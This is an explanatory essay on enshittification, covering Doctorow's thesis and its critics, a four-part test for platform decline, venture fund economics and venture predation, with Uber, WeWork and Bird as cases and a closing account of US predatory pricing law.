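# Enshittification: Startup Growth Incentives and the Decline of User Value in Online Services and AI Products

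## What is enshittification?

Enshittification is the decline of online services that treat their users well while growing, then treat them worse once they find it hard to leave. Cory Doctorow, a writer and longtime activist with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the word this meaning in posts in November 2022 and January 2023. He says he coined the word, though the Oxford English Dictionary has found uses from 2013. The American Dialect Society (2024) chose it as the word of the year for 2023, and in October 2025 Doctorow expanded the idea into a book, *Enshittification*.

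Doctorow's standard example is Amazon. By his account, Amazon's early customers got goods sold below cost, subsidised delivery, generous returns and a search box that put the closest match at the top. In late 2022, a search for "cat beds" returned a first screen consisting entirely of ads, including one for a dog carrier made by Amazon. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post found that ads and Amazon's own products took up more than half of the first five screens. Doctorow built on Fowler's count in *How monopoly enshittified Amazon*, a post on his newsletter, Pluralistic. He added that sellers were paying Amazon 45% or more of each sale in fees because most American households had joined Prime, Amazon's prepaid delivery scheme, and Prime members rarely looked elsewhere.

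In NPR's Planet Money's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025), an Amazon spokesperson called the theory "incorrect" and said selling fees are 15% or less in most categories. Amazon says the higher figure wrongly includes advertising and warehousing, which sellers are free to refuse. Doctorow would reply that sellers who refuse them end up at the bottom of the search results. The two sides therefore disagree less about the amounts than about whether sellers have a real choice.

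### Doctorow's thesis

The most quoted definition comes from Pluralistic's *Tiktok's enshittification*, of 21 January 2023. In it, platforms are at first "good to their users". Then they abuse those users to make things better for their business customers (the sellers, advertisers, publishers or drivers who use the platform to reach users). Then they abuse the business customers too, keep the value for themselves, and finally "die".

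In Doctorow's account, Facebook went through every stage except the last, death. It began with a feed of posts from friends and a promise not to spy on anyone. Once people's friends were all there, it filled the feed with articles from publishers, who gained readers, and with cheap, closely targeted ads, which pleased advertisers. After publishers and advertisers depended on it, Facebook raised ad prices and charged publishers to reach readers who had already chosen to follow them.

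The argument uses several terms, most of them from economics. A *platform* is a service that connects two or more groups and sets the rules for their dealings. Uber, for example, matches riders with drivers and sets the fare. A platform operates in a *two-sided market* if each group uses it to reach the other, as diners and restaurants do on a delivery app. A service has a *network effect* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, a person who joins Facebook gives their relatives another reason to join.

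A *switching cost* is whatever a user loses in money, time, data or contacts by moving to a rival, such as Amazon e-books that will not open in another company's app. *Lock-in* occurs when switching costs or network effects keep people on a service they would otherwise leave. For example, a parent who dislikes Facebook may stay because the school's parents organise everything there. *Surplus* is what someone gains from a deal beyond what they give up for it, so a viewer who would pay $30 a month for a video service and pays $12 has a surplus of $18. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers, deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as letting users subscribe with one tap but requiring a phone call to cancel.

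With these terms Doctorow can restate the thesis as a story about who gets the surplus: first users, then business customers, then shareholders. The link between the stages is lock-in. Doctorow (2023), in *Social Quitting*, an essay he had first posted in November 2022, reasoned that people stay on a social network as long as its benefits to them exceed its costs. A company that need not fear their departure can therefore add ads, surveillance or neglect until almost nothing of the surplus remains. (A later section sets out the economics of why a firm would plan it this way.)

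The same essay uses Facebook's history to show that firms partly create switching costs themselves. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, most of the people it wanted were on MySpace, then the largest social network in the world. Facebook offered them a bot that logged in to their MySpace accounts, brought their waiting messages over to Facebook and posted their replies back, so they could move without giving up their old friends. Once it was dominant, Facebook sued startups that offered its own users a similar way to leave.

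Software lets a firm take advantage of lock-in. In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (May 2024), Doctorow describes "twiddling", in which a platform can change prices, rankings and pay from one moment to the next, and differently for each person. His example is Uber, whose software, he writes, offers better pay to drivers who turn down many jobs, then lowers it in small steps as they grow less choosy. A nineteenth-century mine owner could not have hired enough clerks to adjust pay this way.

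### What critics dispute

The thesis began as a campaigner's essay rather than as research. Its stages, cause and ending are all disputed.

Economists partly agree with Doctorow about the stages. Belleflamme (2025), in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?*, accepts that platforms favour different groups at different times, but the group favoured first need not be the users. A new ride-hailing firm may attract drivers with bonuses, then cut the bonuses and spend the money on passengers, which is nearly the reverse of Doctorow's order. A platform also cannot take *all* the value, because users and business customers create much of it by being there, and if enough of them leave there is less to take. Krugman, in *The General Theory of Enshittification*, leaves out the business customers and argues that any business with network effects does best to offer a very good deal while it builds its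 customer base and a poor one afterwards.

Writers disagree more deeply about the cause, and Doctorow has changed his own view. In January 2023 he called enshittification "a seemingly inevitable consequence" of two-sided markets in which the operator can easily change who gets what. By 2025, in *An Excerpt from Enshittification*, the introduction to his book, he was blaming "specific policy decisions, made by named individuals", which had removed the restraints that once kept firms honest. Krugman thinks the motive was there from the start and dismisses as fantasy the idea that good founders went bad under pressure from venture capital. Belleflamme points to decay where competition was fierce. In China, the delivery firms Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on discounts while squeezing restaurants and couriers. If that counts as enshittification, monopoly cannot be its only cause.

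The weakest part of the theory is its ending, in which users leave. *Social Quitting* opens with a "mass exodus" from Facebook and Twitter, and MySpace, Friendster and Bebo had emptied out before them. But Pixel Envy's *Cory Doctorow Turned His Word of the Year Into a Whole Book* notes that Meta, Facebook's owner, reported growing numbers of Facebook users in the quarters that followed. In Krugman's small model, the customer base stops growing but does not shrink. Belleflamme likewise expects most dominant platforms to survive in a worse but profitable state.

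Doctorow's later versions are closer to this. In 2024 he described platforms as leaving just enough value to keep everyone locked in. In the book, as quoted in Prospect's *The age of enshittenment is here*, they no longer die but "become a giant pile of shit". *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) reports that at a Harvard event in the autumn of 2026 he described a "brittle" equilibrium, in which users hate the service but struggle to leave, and the company lives with the threat that they all will. This is more defensible than the claim that platforms die, but it is also harder to refute, because a platform that carries on for decades is consistent with it.

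### A test for particular cases

Doctorow is happy for people to use the word for anything that has got worse. Used that way it cannot be tested. A narrower claim about a particular service can be, and it has four parts:

1. What users get for what they give has fallen. They may give money, time, attention or personal data.
2. The firm's own choice caused the fall.
3. The firm gains from it.
4. Lock-in keeps users from leaving.

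The test deliberately leaves out the order of the stages, the death of the platform, and who financed the firm. If venture funding were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether it causes enshittification. A subscription service with no business customers can also meet all four conditions, and the test can be applied to sellers or drivers by putting them in the users' place.

Prices and ad load (the amount of advertising for a given amount of use) help show whether the deal got worse. The best evidence that a firm chose the change and gained from it is usually the firm's own A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. If the test showed that a change annoyed people and raised revenue, and the firm then made the change for everyone, the outcome was hardly an accident. Lock-in is the hardest to establish, since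 people also stay with services they like.

Four ordinary events look like enshittification and fail the test.

The end of an introductory discount is the simplest case. If a meal-kit company says that only the first four boxes are half price, a customer charged double for the fifth is getting the deal they signed up for, and can cancel. Cheap taxi rides with no announced end date are a harder case. Krugman would see no difference in logic between enshittification and "penetration pricing", the textbook name for low prices that build a customer base. Under the test, however, the difference is lock-in. Riders who can easily go back to the bus or open another app when fares rise have lost a subsidy, but they are not locked in.

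Outsiders can also ruin a service. MySpace was full of spam, and people who write junk pages for search engines work hard to get past the filters. An operator that fights them and loses has not chosen the decline, but one that stops fighting because the junk is profitable has. Belleflamme's *"Enshittification", Explained* lists laxer vetting of sellers among the ways a dominant platform can let quality slide. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how much the firm spent on keeping the junk out and how much it earned by letting it in.

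Some price rises follow costs. If licence fees go up by a dollar per subscriber and a streaming service charges a dollar more, subscribers are worse off and the firm is no better off. But claims about cost need checking. Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, cited the price of bandwidth when it cut its top streamers' share of revenue, but Doctorow points out in his Amazon post that Twitch buys its bandwidth from Amazon.

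The last is a change in the users. A service that has stayed the same can seem worse as people get used to it or grow older. Ruby Thelot, who teaches at New York University, made a strong version of this case in a 2026 essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in social media companies. Thelot argued that enshittification is not real because more people use Instagram each year, use it for longer and report more satisfaction. 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn't Real* traced the satisfaction claim to a survey of 30,886 customers, which asked about matters such as loading speed, navigation and the relevance of ads. Social media scored 75 out of 100, up 1%. 404 Media countered with polls in which Americans call social media stressful or bad for society. In net.wars' *Network lock-in*, the journalist Wendy Grossman objected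 that Thelot's argument ignores lock-in.

Grossman's objection is the better one. Instagram use could rise either because people love it or because they cannot leave. But the polls in 404 Media's reply do not show a decline either, because a product can be bad for society from its first day, and the test is whether the deal got worse. Neither satisfaction scores nor general disgust can settle that, but measures of the product itself at two dates come much closer.

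Two invented cases show how the test applies. The first, a second-hand marketplace called Attic, meets all four criteria for enshittification. In Attic's third year, the best match for a search appears at the top of the page, but by the tenth year it appears ninth, below eight paid listings, and goods cost no less than before. Attic first tried the new page on a random tenth of its buyers. They took longer to find what they wanted, but revenue per search rose by 12%, so the managers introduced the page for everyone. Buyers complain but stay because nearly all the country's sellers are on Attic, and a seller who moved would lose ten years of ratings.

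A photo-storage service might raise its price from $3 a month to $5 when storage costs it 80 cents more per customer and the subscription now includes an editing tool that a third of customers use. Those customers may well have a better deal than before, while the rest pay $2 more for the same thing. Higher storage costs account for 80 cents of the increase. The firm chose to add the other $1.20, and it gains whatever is left after paying to run the tool. It is unclear whether lock-in keeps customers from leaving, because they can download their pictures but would lose their albums, captions and shared links. New customers' behaviour would be a useful clue, since they have nothing stored and lose nothing by going elsewhere. If they sign up as readily at $5 as they did at $3, the service is probably worth the money. If sign-ups collapse while existing customers stay, lock-in is the likelier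 explanation.

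## Why do venture investors want growth before profit?

Venture capital influences which companies get the money to grow and how fast they must grow, though Krugman may be right that it does not turn good founders bad. Venture funds depend on a few enormous successes, so a company that is merely sound and profitable is of little use to them.

### How a fund works

Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money. The yearbook of the National Venture Capital Association, the American trade body (NVCA, 2026), describes the usual terms. Pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families and other outside investors commit money to a fund with a fixed life, typically ten years plus an extension of a year or two. The fund's managers buy shares in young companies and later cash out through an *exit*, meaning a sale of the company or a stock market listing. The managers charge about 2%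 of the committed money each year, however the fund performs. They also keep about 20% of the profits, usually after investors have recovered their money plus 8% a year.

A venture fund spends part of its ten years choosing companies and selling them. In *Venture Predation* (2023), the law professors Wansley and Weinstein estimate that this leaves a company only five or six years to grow.

Many startups now take longer to go public. NVCA puts the median time from first venture funding to a listing at 7.85 years in 2025, a record. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) reports a median age of 12 years for technology companies that listed that year, compared with 4 in the boom year of 1999 and 9 in 2005. In the third quarter of 2026, only 18 companies went public, while 992 "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion, were still waiting for an exit, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA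 Venture Monitor* (2026). Funds often extend their ten-year terms to cope, but investors who have had little money back are slower to commit to a manager's next fund.

Most companies in a fund contribute very little to its returns. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reported that almost two-thirds of venture financings over the previous decade lost money and fewer than 4% returned at least ten times the investment. Exit value is similarly concentrated across the whole market, with two companies, xAI and Wiz, accounting for 81.2% of the total in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

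### What a $500 million fund needs

Suppose a fund raises $500 million. Fees of 2% a year for ten years take $100 million, leaving $400 million to invest. The outside investors want three times their money, or $1.5 billion. If the fund collects a total of P million dollars from its exits, the managers keep 20% of the profit and the investors receive:

P − 0.2 × (P − 500) = 0.8P + 100

That equals 1,500 when P is 1,750, so the fund has to turn $400 million of investments into $1.75 billion, of which the managers keep $250 million.

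Three times is an ambitious target. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* gives a median of 1.89 times for funds that started in 2017, counting shares the funds have yet to sell. A fund needed 2.53 times to reach the top quarter and 4.08 to reach the top tenth.

Suppose one company supplies 60% of the $1.75 billion, or $1.05 billion. If the fund owns 10% of that company at exit, the company must be worth $10.5 billion. Founder Collective's *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think* counts fewer than a hundred exits above $10 billion among roughly 100,000 venture-backed companies founded since 2000. With the same 10% stake, a $100 million fund needs only a $1 billion exit to get all its money back. But funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of the industry's new capital in the first nine months of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA.

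A company worth $200 million, with steady profits of $20 million a year, hardly helps the $500 million fund. Selling a 10% stake brings in $20 million, and the fund would need 88 such sales to reach its target. If the fund kept its stake and the company paid out all its profit as dividends, the fund would receive $2 million a year.

Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor and training programme Y Combinator, points out another drawback of dividends in his essay *Startup = Growth* (2012). The people who control a private company can hide its profits, for example by overpaying a supplier they own, so an investor who relied on dividends would have to watch the books closely. When the return comes from selling shares, founders and investors get rich together.

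Suppose the founders of the $200 million company could spend everything on expansion, with a 5% chance of reaching $10.5 billion and a 95% chance of ending up with nothing. The fund's stake is worth $52.5 million on average if they gamble and $20 million if they don't. A fund with thirty independent bets like this has a nearly 80% chance that at least one succeeds. The founders have only one company, so they may well prefer not to gamble. Wansley and Weinstein argue that venture capitalists use their board seats to push founders towards extreme risks, because the fund can afford the failures.

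The company need not make a profit before the fund sells, as long as the buyer believes that profits will come. Facebook paid $1 billion for Instagram when it had no revenue. Spotify ended its first day on the stock market worth $26.5 billion without ever having made a profit. In Ritter's data, only 24% of the technology companies that listed in 2025 were profitable. (The next section asks what happens when the growth comes from selling below cost.)

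### What founders learn

Graham defines a startup as "a company designed to grow fast". He writes that good growth during Y Combinator's programme is 5% to 7% a week, 10% is exceptional, and 1% is a sign that the founders have not yet worked out what they are doing. He considers revenue the best measure of growth, followed by active users.

Small differences in weekly growth compound. A company with revenue of $1,000 a month that grows 1% a week will make $7,900 a month after four years. If it grows 5% a week, it will make $25 million a month.

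Graham advises founders to choose a weekly growth rate and treat hitting it as the only thing that matters. "Anything that gets you the growth you need is ipso facto right," he writes. A footnote excludes trickery, such as counting inactive users as active or paying more to attract users than they will ever bring in, because he thinks founders who do this mislead themselves. Harm to users does not come up, and for a new startup it may not need to. Its users can easily leave, so if their number keeps growing, the product is probably good for them. Once users are locked in, revenue growth is much weaker evidence that the product is good for them.

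Investors shared the norm. Venture capitalist Fred Wilson wrote in AVC's *Growth* (2012) that he "could not agree more", and that the "traction" he looks for in a company is another word for growth. But Resolute's *Seeing Different Problems* objected that very fast early growth does not predict strong growth later, since a product in a tiny market can quickly run out of customers.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, popularised a bolder version, called *blitzscaling*, for companies that already have a product people want. They put speed ahead of efficiency, even under great uncertainty, to reach a dominant size before anyone else. Hoffman accepts the waste because he thinks coming second in such a market costs more. The industry's trade body, NVCA, is now somewhat cautious about the idea. It describes the failed 2019 listing of WeWork, an office rental company, as the most public repudiation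 of blitzscaling.

### What changes at the growth stage

In the growth stage, a startup has a working product and raises large rounds of money to expand before its exit. By then it must justify a high valuation. The *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the median valuation before new money at $579 million for Series C, usually the third large round after the initial seed money, and at about $2.4 billion for Series D and later. The median time between rounds was 1.2 to 1.6 years, depending on the stage, and companies that raised again typically did so at about twice their previous valuation.

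Attic, the invented second-hand marketplace from the previous section, has revenue of $50 million in its fifth year, and that revenue is doubling annually. An investor pays $200 million for 20% of the company, valuing it at $1 billion, or twenty times revenue. The investor expects revenue to reach $200 million in two years. If buyers will then pay ten times revenue, Attic will be worth $2 billion.

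Instead, growth slows to 30% a year. After two years, revenue is $84.5 million, and buyers who no longer expect rapid growth offer six times that, about $507 million. Although Attic's revenue has risen by 69%, its value has roughly halved.

Who bears the loss depends on the contract. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares with a *liquidation preference*, which entitles them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything. In a sale, Attic's investor can take either the original $200 million or 20% of the price, whichever is more. Leaving out any earlier investors, the proceeds divide like this:

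| Sale price | Investor receives | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $500 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| $900 million | $200 million | $700 million |
| $3 billion | $600 million | $2.4 billion |

The investor's payment is the same whenever Attic's value is between $200 million and $1 billion. Raising that value from $500 million to $900 million would be an achievement for Attic's employees, but the investor would gain nothing.

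Investors usually also have protection against a *down round*, a later round at a lower share price. Suppose an investor bought 20 million of Attic's 100 million shares for $200 million, or $10 each, and the next round is at $5. Under the harshest clause, a "full ratchet", the investor ends up with the 40 million shares that $200 million would buy at the new price. The investor's stake rises from 20% to 33%, and everyone else's shrinks, before counting the shares sold in the new round. Most contracts use a milder formula. Down rounds made up 15.9% of deals in 2025, the highest percentage in a decade, according to NVCA.

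Staff often accept lower salaries in return for shares, or for options to buy them at a fixed price. An Attic engineer with options at $6 gains nothing by exercising them when the shares are worth $5, and may leave for a company that is still growing. Even before the fall, the headline valuation was too high. NVCA cites research by Gornall and Strebulaev, who found that such figures overstate a company's fair value by about 50%, because they are calculated as if ordinary shares had the same protections as the newest preferred shares.

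A missed growth target can therefore cost the founders part of their stake and some of their best staff. If the company is still losing money, it also needs another round to survive, and has to raise it just when it has disappointed investors. NVCA quotes Rohit Mittal, a founder and investor, on much smaller startups that have built real products but can neither raise more money nor find a buyer. "These aren't bad businesses, they're just wrong cap tables," he says. (A cap table lists who owns what in a company.)

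### When user numbers level off

Graham describes a successful startup's growth as an S-curve that starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens as the company reaches the limits of its market. But its investors may have paid a price that assumes the steep growth will continue.

Revenue is the number of users multiplied by revenue per user. If investors expect Attic's revenue to grow by 40% in a year when its number of buyers grows by 5%, revenue per buyer must rise by about a third to meet that expectation, since 1.40 ÷ 1.05 is about 1.33.

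Attic could enter another country, launch a new product or buy a rival. These options are slow and expensive, and Graham notes that big companies seem to have limited ability to expand into new markets. Attic can earn more from existing users within weeks by adding paid listings or raising its *take rate*, the share of each sale it keeps. Its page of paid listings raised revenue per search by 12%, which would supply more than a third of the required increase at almost no extra cost.

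A firm can earn more per user without hurting anyone. *Monetisation* is any way of earning revenue from a service, including selling a delivery service that Attic's sellers are glad to have. *Extraction* is monetisation that raises the firm's revenue by lowering what users or business customers get. Revenue from extraction counts as much towards a growth target as any other revenue. When the easy improvements run out, managers therefore have a reason to try extraction, especially if users cannot easily leave.

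An exit does not remove this pressure to grow, because people who buy shares at a listing may also have paid for growth. Any company whose share price assumes growth faces the same pressure, whoever financed its early years.

### What the money makes possible

Some products barely work until they have many users. A marketplace with fifty sellers is of little use to buyers, and a ride-hailing app needs enough drivers in a city before anyone will rely on it. Others, such as new drugs, may take years of research before the first sale. Few banks would lend to such businesses, and founders could seldom fund them from revenue. Even a startup that could fund itself risks losing the market to a faster rival, particularly where there are network effects. Graham writes that raising money "lets you choose your growth rate."

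Venture capital also seems to produce more inventions than its size would suggest. NVCA reports Kortum and Lerner's finding that a dollar of venture capital yields three to four times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research spending. The investors' involvement appears to matter as well as their money. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend found that when new airline routes made it quicker for investors to visit companies they had already funded, those companies innovated more and were more likely to have a successful exit. This is good evidence that involvement has an effect, because the routes changed travel times rather than the choice of companies.

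This research is stronger evidence for venture capital than for growth before profit. Patents are a reasonable way to judge Genentech, the biotechnology company that the venture firm Kleiner Perkins backed with $100,000 in the 1970s, but they are little help in judging whether Instagram serves its users better now than it did when Facebook bought it.

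## Can investors profit from losses the company never recovers?

A startup can grow quickly by charging less than its product costs to provide. This may be sensible, since a new platform often has to pay its first users to join. But Wansley and Weinstein argue that some startups use investors' money to drive rivals out of business, and that those investors can profit even if the company never earns the money back. They call this strategy *venture predation*.

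### The old case against predatory pricing

In ordinary *predatory pricing*, a firm sells below cost until its rivals give up. It then recovers its losses by raising prices above the level that competition would allow, a step economists call *recoupment*.

In 1958 John McGee, an economist of the Chicago School, which doubted much of antitrust law, argued that pricing below cost to drive out rivals would have been foolish even for Standard Oil. A predator with 75% of the market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so at equal costs it also loses three times as much. Rivals can close temporarily and return when prices rise, and new firms can join them. Buying the rivals would be quicker. McGee also wondered how a firm could win a monopoly through a price war when the usual account assumed it already had a monopoly to pay for the war.

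Later economists pointed out that McGee assumed everyone knows everyone else's costs. A bank that cannot tell whether a firm's low prices come from efficiency or subsidy may stop lending to the firm's rivals. A firm that drives one challenger out of business may also deter the next. According to Wansley and Weinstein, most economists now accept that predatory pricing can be rational but have struggled to find real examples.

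### How venture predation works

The strategy has three steps:

1. Venture investors give a startup a war chest.
2. The startup sells below cost, takes customers from its rivals and drives them out.
3. Once it looks dominant, the investors, and often the founders, sell their shares to people who expect monopoly profits.

This deals with most of McGee's objections. The startup doesn't need a monopoly to begin with, because outside investors fund its losses. They can tolerate losses that grow with market share if market share also raises the company's value. New rivals may well appear when prices rise, but by then the early investors will have sold their shares. To do that, they need only a buyer who believes the company will recover its losses.

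Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 10% of a delivery startup. The startup loses $1 billion undercutting its rivals, and later funding rounds reduce the fund's stake to 5%. Buyers think the company has a 20% chance of becoming a monopoly worth $30 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, so they value it at $6 billion. The fund sells them its stake for $300 million, thirty times what it paid. Two years later new competitors arrive and the company collapses. The fund keeps its $300 million, while the buyers lose their whole investment, although their bet was reasonable when they made it.

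Founders, who have only one company to gamble with, can increasingly sell some of their shares privately, years before an exit.

### Uber's subsidies

Uber began in San Francisco as a way to book luxury cars for about one and a half times the taxi fare. Two other startups, Sidecar and then Lyft, let people drive passengers in their own cars. Uber asked the city's regulators to shut them down, then copied them when the city did nothing. By the time Uber listed on the stock market in 2019, it had raised about $24 billion from private investors.

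Much of that money went on bonuses for drivers and cheap or free rides for passengers. A 2014 advertisement announced a price cut that made Uber's basic service "50% cheaper than a taxi". Most cities fixed taxi fares by regulation, so taxi companies could not respond. In New York, ride-hailing apps had 12% of the combined taxi and ride-hailing market in January 2015 and 76% in February 2020. (These figures include Lyft and smaller apps as well as Uber.)

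Lyft was harder to beat because it had venture money too. Uber employees set up fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying nearby drivers, and Uber offered bonuses to people who drove for both companies. Even so, Uber's share of American ride-hailing fell from over 90% in early 2015 to about 75% in 2023.

The subsidies were expensive. Uber made an operating loss of $644 million in 2014 and about twice that in 2015. It lost at least $3 billion in each of the next three years, with a peak of $4.1 billion in 2017. The five-year total was about $12 billion. Wansley and Weinstein recount that before Uber went public, its executives told investors to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25% once "competitive pressures" had eased.

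Bankers had talked of a valuation of $120 billion, but Uber went public at $82.4 billion and ended its first day at $69.7 billion, below its last private valuation. The venture firm Benchmark, which had invested $9 million in 2011, still made about $5.8 billion, more than 600 times its investment. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, had already sold $1.4 billion of shares privately.

CNBC reported that an Uber or Lyft ride cost 92% more in July 2021 than in January 2018, but blamed the increase on a shortage of drivers. Uber reported its first operating profit for the second quarter of 2023. Wansley and Weinstein, writing that year, doubted that the profits would last.

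Uber was still profitable in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating profit of $1.4 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's results. At that rate it would earn back $12 billion in a little over two years, ignoring its losses after 2018 and what investors could have earned elsewhere. Its adjusted profit, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, was $3.0 billion. That is about 20% of revenue but only 5% of gross bookings, the total value of what customers ordered. Uber is therefore close to the promised 25% only if the promise referred to revenue rather than gross bookings.

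Uber may yet recover its losses, which makes it a less striking example than it was in 2023. But Benchmark was able to profit from its investment before knowing whether Uber would recover them.

### What happened to drivers' pay

Uber's finances may have improved partly at drivers' expense. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, had used data protection law to get the drivers' records from Uber on their behalf.

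Uber used to take a fixed share of each British fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced *dynamic pricing*, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber's median share then rose to 29%. It kept more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger paid on others. Its mean share stayed at 25%, which supports Uber's claim that its share was stable. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), reported the rise to 29% without saying that this was the median.

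Uber takes a bigger cut of expensive trips, so it can keep a larger share of total fares even if its mean take rate stays the same. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean take rate is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier period included the pandemic, so part of the rise may reflect a recovery in demand.

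Drivers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and counting the time they spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and their vehicles out of this. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and on that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Longer waits therefore account for most of the drop.

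In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), a spokesperson said Uber did not recognise the study's figures. The spokesperson said British drivers had taken home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that each received a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber had earned. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer.

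More seriously, the researchers note that the drivers were volunteers, who may have had more complaints about Uber than most, and that the data cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in demand or in the number of drivers. American evidence is even more limited. *FairFare* (2025) puts Uber's overall take rate at 30% across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, but it pools rides from 2017 to 2024, so it cannot show whether the rate went up.

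### WeWork and Bird

WeWork is a better example than Uber of investors profiting from losses the company never recovered. It took long leases on offices and rented out desks for short periods. According to Wansley and Weinstein, it opened next door to smaller competitors and offered their tenants cheap or free space. When the founder of one competitor, NextSpace, tried to raise money to compete, venture capitalists asked why they should back NextSpace instead of WeWork.

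Private investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in 2019. When the company published its accounts to prepare for a listing, they showed a loss of $1.69 billion for 2018, and within weeks it had to cancel the listing. By 2023 it was worth less than $2 billion. The Japanese investor SoftBank, which had invested or lent over $20 billion, lost most of it. Benchmark, also an early investor in WeWork, had reportedly sold $315.5 million of shares before the collapse, about fifteen times what it had invested. WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, had taken out $700 million through share sales and loans.

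Bird, a scooter rental company, put far more electric scooters on pavements than riders needed, so that the nearest one would usually be a Bird. But Lime and other venture-backed startups did much the same, and no company came to dominate the market. According to its own accounts, Bird lost $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Its founder, Travis VanderZanden, who had worked for Lyft and Uber, sold $44 million of shares nine months after the first scooters appeared.

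### Predation, hope or plain error?

Wansley and Weinstein think it is hindsight to say that the people who bought these shares made a mistake and will know better next time. In 2014 the technology analyst Ben Thompson expected Uber to become a monopoly, and Uber lost much of its lead over Lyft only after a series of scandals. Even a small chance of owning the next Google may be worth a high price.

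This is a good explanation of why investors bought, but they may not keep buying. After enough losses like those on WeWork, they should offer less, and early investors will then have less reason to pay for price wars. The authors themselves suspect that low interest rates and plentiful venture money made the strategy easier in the late 2010s.

They also treat secrecy as important, since private companies need not publish their accounts. Secrecy seems to have mattered less in Uber's case. In January 2016 the press published leaked accounts showing heavy losses, and investors went on to fund another $10 billion in losses.

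A company may also lose money because it honestly expects to become more efficient, or because it is subsidising riders and drivers only until it has enough of both. Wansley and Weinstein don't object to that. They call low prices predatory when a company aims them at particular rivals and maintains them long after it has enough users. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Venture Predation* (2023), Wansley suggests that startups sometimes turn to predation after they try to invent something better, fail, and discover that cash is a great way to compete.

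Uber is a difficult case. It spent more than $2.5 billion trying to develop self-driving cars, which would have saved it the cost of drivers. Wansley and Weinstein take this as a sign that Kalanick knew the existing business was unprofitable. But the spending is also evidence that he expected real cost savings and was using subsidies to keep Uber going until they arrived.

A large, established company could also fund a price war from its other businesses, and the paper concedes that a private equity firm or an "eccentric billionaire" could finance one. But it argues that venture capitalists are unusually well suited to it, because they are used to enormous losses and can discuss strategy with founders in private. A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and it can't easily justify losses to shareholders by telling them about an illegal plan. Bird seems to have agreed, because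 it told investors that Uber and Lyft "won't subsidize prices" while those two companies were preparing to list. These are reasons to expect predation more often from venture-backed startups, but they don't rule out predation funded in other ways.

### Did riders lose?

Uber riders in the mid-2010s got a bargain, and the later fare rises do not prove that they eventually paid for it. A $10 fare that rises 92% becomes $19.20. If the ride costs $19 to provide, including a normal return for investors, the rider has lost a subsidy but is not paying a monopoly price.

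Suppose the competitive fare is $15. A rider who takes 50 rides a year at $10 saves $1,250 over five years. If the fare then rises to $17, the rider overpays by $100 a year, and it takes twelve and a half years for the overpayments to cancel out the savings. A student who moves to the city in the sixth year pays the higher fare without ever having received the discount.

Wansley and Weinstein distinguish three outcomes. If the company recoups all its losses, customers lose more than they gained. If it never dominates the market, as with Bird, its investors have simply subsidized customers. In 2023 they placed Uber between these two outcomes, because it had beaten most of its rivals but might not be charging more than a competitive fare. They accept that customers as a group are still ahead in this middle case. Uber's profits since then make excessive fares more plausible, but those profits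 could also come from lower costs, food delivery or paying drivers less.

The paper describes other possible victims. A taxi driver might buy a car to drive for Uber, not realising that investors were subsidising the pay. A city might put off spending on public transport because Uber looked cheap. Riders may have missed out on better services from companies that went under, and the billions spent on cheap rides could have gone into new technology. These harms are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure any of them. On the evidence so far, riders as a group probably gained, while taxi companies and some drivers have a stronger case that they were harmed.

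### What US law requires

Plaintiffs' success rate in reported American predatory pricing cases had reached 78% before 1975. That year, the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner published an article arguing that predation was unlikely and that courts needed a stricter test. The success rate over the next seven years was 8%.

In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), a dispute over cheap cigarettes, the Supreme Court set the present test. A plaintiff has to prove two things:

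1. The defendant's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs.
2. The defendant had a "reasonable prospect", or under the main monopoly statute a "dangerous probability", of recouping its losses.

To satisfy the second part, the plaintiff must show that the low prices could drive out rivals or force them to raise their own prices, and that new competitors could not enter quickly enough to stop the company from recouping its losses. The Court reasoned that if a company never recoups its losses, its customers have simply paid lower prices.

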